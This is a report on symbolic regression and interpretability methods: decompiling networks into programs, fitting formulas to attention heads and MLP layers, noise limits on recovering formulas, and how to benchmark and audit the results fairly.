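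For a network that adds two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS labeled with two bits. The resulting program computes, for each pair of digits c and d,

output = carry XOR c XOR d,  new carry = 1 if carry + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

This is the addition method taught in school, applied to binary numbers. With 3 + 1, or 11 + 01 in binary, the rightmost digits are 1 and 1, which give 0 and carry 1. The next digits are 1 and 0, which with the carry also give 0 and carry 1. The last carry gives the leading 1, so the answer is 100, which is binary for 4. Michaud and colleagues also used a proof tool to verify that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including numbers they had never tested.

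MIPS produced a program with 100% accuracy on 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, working from examples, solved 30, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't. Today's language models would probably do much better, so the comparison matters less now than the failures. MIPS failed when noise blurred the clusters or when the network stored information as continuous quantities, as in tasks about finding the most common number. The networks were also tiny, with at most 81 numbers in the hidden state, and the benchmark left out any task the networks couldn't learn perfectly.

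In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) turn small transformers into readable programs. They first rewrite the network as an equivalent program, then delete every line that hardly affects the output. For one network that finds the most frequent character in a string, this cut the program from 16,201,616 lines to three. They count a program as successful if it gives the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs, so it can still differ from the network on up to one input in ten.

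Huang and colleagues' method worked on all eight algorithmic tasks where the network handled strings longer than those in its training data. On formal languages, such as balanced brackets, it worked for 9 of the 14 networks that did so. It failed on every task where the network didn't generalize to longer strings. A short program therefore seems to exist mainly when a network has learned a general rule. They think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though parts of one might.

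### Formulas for parts of language models

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much each word draws on the other words. They showed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, examples of a head's attention pattern and asked it to write a Python program that predicts the pattern from the text. Doing this for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150 in total. They then matched each head with the program that fit it best from the whole collection.

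Their measure of fidelity adds up the smaller of the head's and the program's attention weights for every pair of words, and divides by the sum of the larger ones. If a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the first word and 0.2 on the previous word, a program that puts everything on the first word scores 0.8/1.2 = 0.67. The average scores were 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, though the appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. A very simple program can therefore score about 70%, and many of the best programs attend mainly to the first word.

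Hayes and colleagues also replaced heads in the models with the programs. Replacing the 25% of heads that the programs matched best raised perplexity by 16% or more, depending on the model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Scores on question-answering tests changed little until 30 to 40% of heads had been replaced.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because deleting the same heads did about as little harm to those scores until about half the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama were gone. The programs did better than deletion only beyond that point. They also replace only the calculation of which tokens a head attends to, while the head's learned weights still determine what information it passes on. A substantial share of heads scored below 60%, so much of the attention in these models still has no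 good program.

Tan and colleagues replaced larger parts, the MLP layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each of its 28 MLP layers has about 41 million weights and turns 1,536 numbers into 1,536 others. That is far too many variables for symbolic regression, so they used principal component analysis to keep only the 32 input directions and 8 output directions in which the data varied most. They then used PySR to fit one formula to each output direction. The table shows how much perplexity rose from its original 10.79 as they replaced more layers, starting with those that mattered least.

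| Layers replaced | Formulas | Compression only | Layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 |

In the "compression only" test, the original layer still runs, but its input is reduced to the 32 directions and its output to 8. For one layer, this does slightly more harm than the formulas, so Tan and colleagues conclude that the compression is the main problem. Removing the least important layer raises perplexity by 0.57, while replacing it with formulas raises perplexity by 0.44, so by this measure the formulas recover only about a fifth of what the layer contributes. The first two layers are much harder to replace, and formulas for the second raise perplexity by nearly 2,000.

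The compression may also drop the most interesting behavior. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that learned one easy feature and one hard one. Keeping only two principal components preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until at least four were kept. An auditor looking for rare or subtle behavior in a language model can expect the same risk.

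Eight formulas in 32 variables are hard to audit because each variable is a mixture of 1,536 internal numbers and has no name or unit. Converting to and from the compressed form takes about 61,000 more numbers. Tan and colleagues present these formulas mainly as a way to make the model run faster, and replacing seven layers with formulas made it 19% faster.

They also fitted formulas to a language model's answers without looking inside it. For products of two three-digit numbers, Llama-3.2-1B behaved like

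x₁·(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3·sin(x₀)))

Tan and colleagues interpret the extra term as a systematic error, but it seems more likely to fit scattered mistakes, because the sine of a three-digit whole number is close to random. The correct formula, x₀x₁, was also on the Pareto front.

### Does the formula explain the network?

Researchers disagree about whether reproducing a network's outputs is enough to explain it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that an explanation must match the network's internal mechanisms as well as its inputs and outputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) instead treats every explanation as a simpler stand-in that should answer a chosen set of questions about the network. Those questions can include what would happen if part of the network were changed.

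Of the two KANs that learned to multiply, one computes xy as ((x + y)² − (x² + y²))/2 and the other as ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. The formula xy has perfect fidelity to both, but it can't describe how both of them work. Someone who knows only the formula couldn't predict that, for x = 3 and y = 5, setting the second middle node to zero changes the first network's output from 15 to 32 and the second's from 15 to 16.

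The formula xy is enough for an auditor who only wants to know what a network will output, if it holds for every input the network will receive. The mechanism matters when the auditor wants to edit the network or predict its behavior on unfamiliar inputs, where a formula that closely matches the network on the tested inputs may fail, as in the toy example. Replacing a part of the network and observing the result, as Hayes and colleagues did, is better evidence about mechanism than matching outputs, but only if the part was contributing to the output. The auditor can check this by deleting the part.

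The dispute matters much less when people can discard the network and run the formula. Cosmologists can use the dark-matter formula directly and test it on new simulations, and the binary adder has a proof. Nobody can yet do this with a language model. In one model, replacing ten of the 28 MLP layers with formulas nearly tripled the perplexity.

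## What evidence would show that one method's formulas deserve more trust?

If the measurements are noisy enough, a simple wrong formula fits them as well as the true one, so no search, however good, can identify the true formula from the data. In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022) worked out how much noise this takes.

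They rank formulas by description length, the amount of information needed to write down a formula and then to write down the data with its help. Apart from terms that are equal for all formulas,

description length = (N/2)·ln(mean squared error) + (k/2)·ln N − ln p

Here N is the number of measurements, k is the number of fitted constants, and p is the formula's probability before anyone sees the data. p depends on how often each operator appears in a collection of real formulas, so long formulas usually start with a low probability. The formula with the shortest description is the most probable, and each extra unit of length divides a formula's odds by e, about 2.7.

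A constant has no operators, so it starts with a high probability. Once the noise is so large that a constant has a shorter description than the true formula, no method can identify the true formula from the data alone. With many measurements, this happens when the typical size of the noise reaches about

√( N·V / (2Δ + (k − 1)·ln N) )

where V is the variance of the true formula's output over the sampled range, and Δ is the logarithm of how much more probable the constant was beforehand.

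For the running example, exp(sin(πx) + y²), with x and y between −1 and 1, V is 1.96. Suppose that Δ is 20, which makes the constant formula about 500 million times as probable beforehand, and that the only fitted constant in the true formula is the one inside the sine. With 100 measurements, the limit is then 2.2, above the formula's own typical variation of 1.4. Four times as much data doubles the limit, so with enough data the true formula becomes the most probable at any noise level.

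Recovery can fail before that limit is reached, because other wrong formulas can become more probable than the true one before a constant does. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues tested two formulas on 40 simulated datasets at each noise level. For one of them, with 100 measurements, a wrong formula became more probable than the true one on some datasets at a noise of about 0.6, and on nearly all of them above 2. Between those levels, predictions on new data were worse than the noise alone would explain. At high noise, the wrong formulas predicted about as well as the true one, because the noise caused almost all of the error. Good predictions on noisy data are therefore weak evidence that a program has found the true formula.

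The same arithmetic applies to the earlier example of x² and x² + log x. Suppose the logarithm adds 5 units to the formula's description. With 100 measurements between x = 1 and x = 10, the true formula, x² + log x, scores better than x² until the noise reaches about 5, or 13% of the average output. With 100 measurements between 900 and 1,100, the limit is about 21, which is only 0.002% of the output. The formula x² + 6.9 is even harder to rule out over that range, because log x varies only from 6.8 to 7.0. Solving this problem takes measurements at small x rather than better software.

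Knowledge from outside the data can also help. The proof assumes Gaussian noise and no information beyond the measurements. A physicist who knows the units or a relevant theory may be able to reject a rival formula that no program could reject from the measurements alone.

### Five properties to test

"Trust" covers several properties, and a method can have some without the others. Each needs its own kind of study.

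| Property | Study that tests it | What the study cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Run the method on data from known formulas | Whether unknown laws resemble the known ones |
| Stability | Repeat the search with new random starts, settings and samples | Whether a formula that keeps coming back is right |
| Accuracy outside the sampled range | Withhold a whole region of the data | Whether the formula holds still further out |
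| Calibrated doubt | Compare the stated probabilities with how often the formulas were right | Whether the probabilities hold for other kinds of law |
| Errors a reader can find | Give reviewers formulas with known faults | Whether a formula with no visible fault is right |

Stability across repeated runs is the easiest to test, because it doesn't require knowing the true formula. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) describes a program in which a language model proposes terms and the search drops those that contribute little. In 25 runs on simulated lung tumors under chemotherapy and radiotherapy, the terms for drug clearance and for cells killed by radiation appeared in every formula. The true term for tumor growth, x·log x, appeared in only 12. The other 13 runs approximated it with terms such as √x and had errors more than 20 times as high, so a user could have told the two groups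 apart.

One true term, for damage that grows with the square of the radiation dose, appeared in none of the 25 runs because its effect was tiny at the simulated doses. Runs can therefore agree because they all missed the same term. Disagreement is more informative, because if two runs with different random starts return different formulas, either at least one is wrong or the data cannot distinguish them. This matters a lot for KANs, whose results can change greatly with the random start and the settings.

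The same study includes a better test than repetition. The researchers fitted data on where the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA pauses. One formula implied that methylation, a chemical tag on DNA, makes pauses weaker. This effect appeared in 7 of 10 runs on one set of measurements and 6 of 10 on another. They then tested the prediction, which could easily have failed, by treating human cancer cells with a drug that removes methylation. The pauses became more frequent and stronger. The experiment supports only the direction of one effect, though, and the drug may affect pausing in other ways.

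### Testing outside the sampled range

Newton's law of cooling shows why a study should withhold a whole region of the data instead of random rows. The law is

T = room + (start − room)·e^(−kt)

A cup of coffee at 90 °C cools in a room at 20 °C, with a cooling constant k = 0.05 per minute. Over the first 35 minutes, the best-fitting cubic polynomial has a typical error of about 0.06 °C, so it would get an excellent score on random rows from that period. After 70 minutes the coffee is at 22 °C, but the cubic gives −13 °C. Kahlmeyer and colleagues found a similar failure in their own cooling example.

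A KAN fails differently because its splines fade to zero outside the grid. The standard design adds a few grid points beyond each end, so a cubic spline reaches zero three grid intervals past the end of the grid (Noorizadegan and colleagues). With a five-interval grid over the 35 minutes, each interval lasts 7 minutes, and the spline is exactly zero from minute 56. The edge function is then only the fixed term w_b·b(t), which by then is almost exactly the straight line w_b·t. With a single edge and w_b = 0.1, the network would give 7 °C at minute 70. *Convolutional Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) and *Kolmogorov Arnold Networks and Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (Gaonkar et al., 2026) both note that a KAN whose inputs mostly fall outside its grids behaves like an MLP that uses b as its fixed curve.

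Moving the grids during training keeps the training data within them but adds no information about the function outside them. Noorizadegan and colleagues describe another design that squeezes the values between layers into the range from −1 to 1. This keeps the inputs to later splines within their grids, but the output can only level off far from the data. An extrapolation test on a KAN before symbolification therefore mostly measures these design choices. The test is much more useful after symbolification, because it can reveal a wrongly chosen function, such as a bell curve in place of a sine.

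Some benchmarks already withhold part of the range. *MDBench*, by Ziaei Bideh, Georgievska and Gryak, compared 12 methods on 77 systems of differential equations, using the first 60% of each time series for training, the next 20% for choosing settings and the last 20% for testing. This is stricter than a random split, but the last 20% doesn't always contain new states, because an oscillating system passes through the same states repeatedly.

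*LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested language-model methods inside and outside the range of the training data, and every method had a larger error outside it. Methods that recovered more formulas also tended to extrapolate better. So when nobody knows the true formula, a test on withheld data is a reasonable substitute for checking recovery, though an imperfect one, as the example of x² and x² + log x shows.

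### Knowing when to doubt a formula

Description length shows how close the runner-up was, which a program that returns only one formula does not. In the table near the start of the report, the spurious term 0.02x lowered the mean squared error from 0.0100 to 0.0099 on 100 measurements. This shortens the description by 50·ln(0.0100/0.0099) = 0.5, but the extra constant lengthens it by ½·ln 100 = 2.3. The true formula is therefore about e^1.8, or 6, times as probable as the one with the spurious term, even before counting the extra operators. PySR's Pareto front would include both formulas but not these odds.

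*Bayesian symbolic regression* (Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2025) recommends keeping all the plausible formulas, because many quite different formulas have similar description lengths near the noise limit. The paper describes this as the usual situation with real data. An auditor could then check whether the plausible formulas agree on the question that matters. For example, if they all predict a stopping distance below 60 meters for a car, it may not matter which one is true.

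Guimerà and Sales-Pardo also gave PySR data with no relationship to find, only the number 31 plus noise, at three sample sizes and four noise levels. With default settings, PySR returned a more complicated formula every time. They attribute this to its rule for picking a formula from the front, which relies on a sharp drop in error. A constant is the simplest formula on the front, so there is never a drop before it. Their own Bayesian program returned a constant every time. They chose the test and helped to develop the program that passed it, but the result is easy to check. Every comparison should include some datasets like this. A genetic program should return a constant on them, and a KAN's pruning should remove every edge.

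To test calibration, one runs a program on many problems with known answers, collects the formulas to which it gave a probability of about 80%, and counts how many were right. If only half were, the program is overconfident. The benchmarks in the previous sections don't measure this, and most programs don't report a probability to test. A good result would also depend on the test formulas, because a program that gives short formulas a higher starting probability will look well calibrated on a benchmark full of them. The choice of test formulas matters less with more data, since the fit eventually outweighs the starting probabilities.

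### Keeping the comparison fair

Keeping formulas secret, as ERBench does, stops developers from tuning their methods to the answers. Language models may also remember a published law from its variable names, so Shojaee and colleagues built 239 problems to prevent this. Of these, 111 are rearranged physics equations, the set that supplied six of AutoSR's test problems. Coulomb's law, for example, could be rearranged as r = √(kq₁q₂/F). They dropped any problem that a language model could solve without seeing the data. The other 128 combine familiar terms with invented ones. A chemical reaction rate might contain the standard term −kA², where A is a concentration, and a new term such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴). Two experts checked that the resulting formulas were plausible.

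The paper's peak recovery rate of 28.1% on the problems with invented terms is one method's score on the 25 materials problems alone. When its results are weighted by the number of problems in each field, no method recovered more than about 14% of the 128. The models in that study are old now, so its design is more useful than its scores. In one control, the model gets the problem description but no data. With GPT-4o-mini, this control recovered 7% of the rearranged equations, compared with 31.5% for the best method, which gives a rough idea of how much memory contributes.

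Altering a formula doesn't fully remove the problem. *A-SR* (2026) notes that a rearranged equation can keep recognizable parts and that the problem description can give hints. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, measured the effect with 14 language models on 118 problems from current research. They first asked each model to write the published formula from the variable names alone. All 14 models succeeded on 11 problems, and none succeeded on 46. The models then ran simulated experiments on altered versions of the laws.

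| Problems | Found the published part | Found the whole altered law |
|---|---|---|
| All models knew the formula | 92% | 12–13% |
| No model knew the formula | 61% | 12–13% |

Memorization helped models find the familiar part of a law but hardly helped with the new part. GPT-6, the strongest model, found 42% of the altered laws and 39% of those whose published formula no model had memorized. A benchmark of published laws would not show this difference, so a comparison that includes language models should score the altered part separately.

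Computing budgets are harder to equalize. Shojaee and colleagues allowed each method 1,000 calls to a language model per problem, but one of the methods, LaSR, also runs PySR's evolutionary search between calls. Genetic programming and KANs have no common unit of computation, since work is counted in formulas for the first and training steps for the second. It is probably best to give both the same running time on the same machine and report results at several time limits, because one method may lead after a minute and the other after a day. Researchers should also run every method themselves. *L2G-SR* (2026) takes all its rivals' scores from two earlier papers, so its lead could partly reflect differences in how the studies were run.

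Both methods should also get the same functions and hints. If the KAN's list of functions includes tanh, the genetic program's list should too. A maximum length, a transformed input or a manual correction counts as a hint, and in the study of particle masses such help made the KAN look better than it was. Someone with no stake in the result should tune the settings. Ziaei Bideh and colleagues came close to this by limiting each experiment to 12 hours and searching over settings automatically, but they left the genetic programs at their recommended defaults, so the methods weren't tuned equally. They also didn't test a KAN. Tuning on a standard benchmark may not carry over to real measurements, as *cp3-bench* (2024) warns for cosmology.

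Exhaustive search gives a benchmark that doesn't depend on which other methods a study includes. Fong and Motani (2025), in *Pareto-Optimal Fronts for Benchmarking Symbolic Regression Algorithms*, searched all short formulas for 34 SRBench datasets and recorded the best R² at each length. Suppose a program returns a nine-node formula with an R² of 0.90. If the best possible nine-node formula reaches 0.91, the program did well and the data are hard to fit at that length, but if the best reaches 0.99, the program's search failed.

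This comparison is limited because exhaustive search is only possible for short formulas and the best fit at a given length may not be the true formula. Some constants may also need better fitting, although the eight optimizers that Fong and Motani compared gave similar results. A formula from a KAN usually has to be simplified before the comparison makes sense. The running example has 31 nodes with its 12 constants written out, while the true formula has nine, counting the exponent 2 as a node in both.

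### How many formulas are enough?

Suppose that one method recovers 30% of formulas and another recovers 40%. A study should have a good chance of detecting this gap, conventionally 80%, while running only a 5% risk of reporting a gap where none exists. If each method gets its own random set of formulas, each set needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 350

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

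Testing both methods on the same formulas usually reduces the number needed, because the methods tend to succeed on the same easy formulas, and only the formulas on which they differ help show which method is better. If both methods recover 25% of the formulas, only the weaker recovers another 5%, and only the stronger another 15%, then about 155 formulas are enough. If the methods had the same overall recovery rates but never succeeded on the same formula, the study would need about 550. That case is extreme, but the methods will probably succeed on somewhat different formulas, since genetic programs handle products easily and KANs can fit curves that are missing from the library.

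Most of the studies in the previous sections are too small to reliably detect a ten-point gap between methods. With separate sets of 120 formulas, the size of SRSD, a study can reliably detect a gap of about 17 points. With 1,000, the size of ERBench's secret set, it can detect about 6. Running a method from 30 random starts on each of ten formulas still gives a sample of only ten formulas.

Repeated runs are also needed because a study that ran each method only once could mistake variation between runs for a difference between methods. PySR's recovery rate on ERBench was 29%, with a standard deviation of 4 points over five runs. If luck had affected each of the 1,000 formulas independently, the standard deviation would have been at most 1.4 points. Something that affected many formulas at once must have varied between runs, perhaps the sampled data or the load on the computer.

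### A blind audit

None of these tests measures whether people can find the errors in a formula. A blind audit could, and a small one would work like this:

1. A neutral team chooses 40 altered formulas from fields that the reviewers know, generates noisy data, and runs a genetic program and a KAN on each dataset.
2. The team simplifies all the results with the same algebra program, rounds the constants in the same way and removes the programs' names.
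3. It makes a second copy of each result and plants one fault in it, such as a missing variable, a reversed sign, wrong units, or a denominator that reaches zero within the range of use.
4. Each of 20 reviewers sees one version of each of the 40 problems, 20 from each method, half of them with planted faults. The reviewers also get the variables' names, units and ranges, a computer, and ten minutes per formula.
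5. The reviewers mark any fault, state how sure they are, and guess which method produced the formula.

The main result is the share of planted faults that reviewers find in each method's formulas. The clean copies are just as important, because a reviewer who objects to everything would find every planted fault. Both methods will have made mistakes of their own, so a clean copy may still be wrong. The team knows the true formulas and can check whether an unexpected objection is justified.

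This design gives 200 judgments of planted faults for each method. Distinguishing a 60% detection rate from a 45% one takes about 170 if the judgments are independent. They aren't quite independent, because reviewers differ in skill and some faults are easier to see, so 20 reviewers is close to the minimum. The work would take each reviewer nearly seven hours.

The blinding will be imperfect, because a KAN's formula often has nested functions and many constants, and an experienced reviewer may recognize it. If the guesses in the last step are right much more than half the time, opinions about the methods may have influenced the results. Even so, the test would improve on the one by de Franca and colleagues, in which a single expert saw the programs' names.

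Software could do part of the reviewing. Huang and colleagues wrote a fixed list of scientific requirements for each problem and had a language model test each formula against it by running code. On a sample of 135 items, the language model agreed with a panel of five experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The checks caught faults that didn't show up in the error. For example, one model's best-fitting formula for nuclear data contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in accuracy, the more accurate one was also the more scientifically valid only 54% of the time, counting ties as half.

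The audit also needs a group of reviewers who see only the predictions. In the experiments on apartment prices, people who saw a model's coefficients were worse at noticing its mistakes. If the same happened here, reviewers could catch more errors with the more readable formulas than with the other method's, but still fewer than with no formula.
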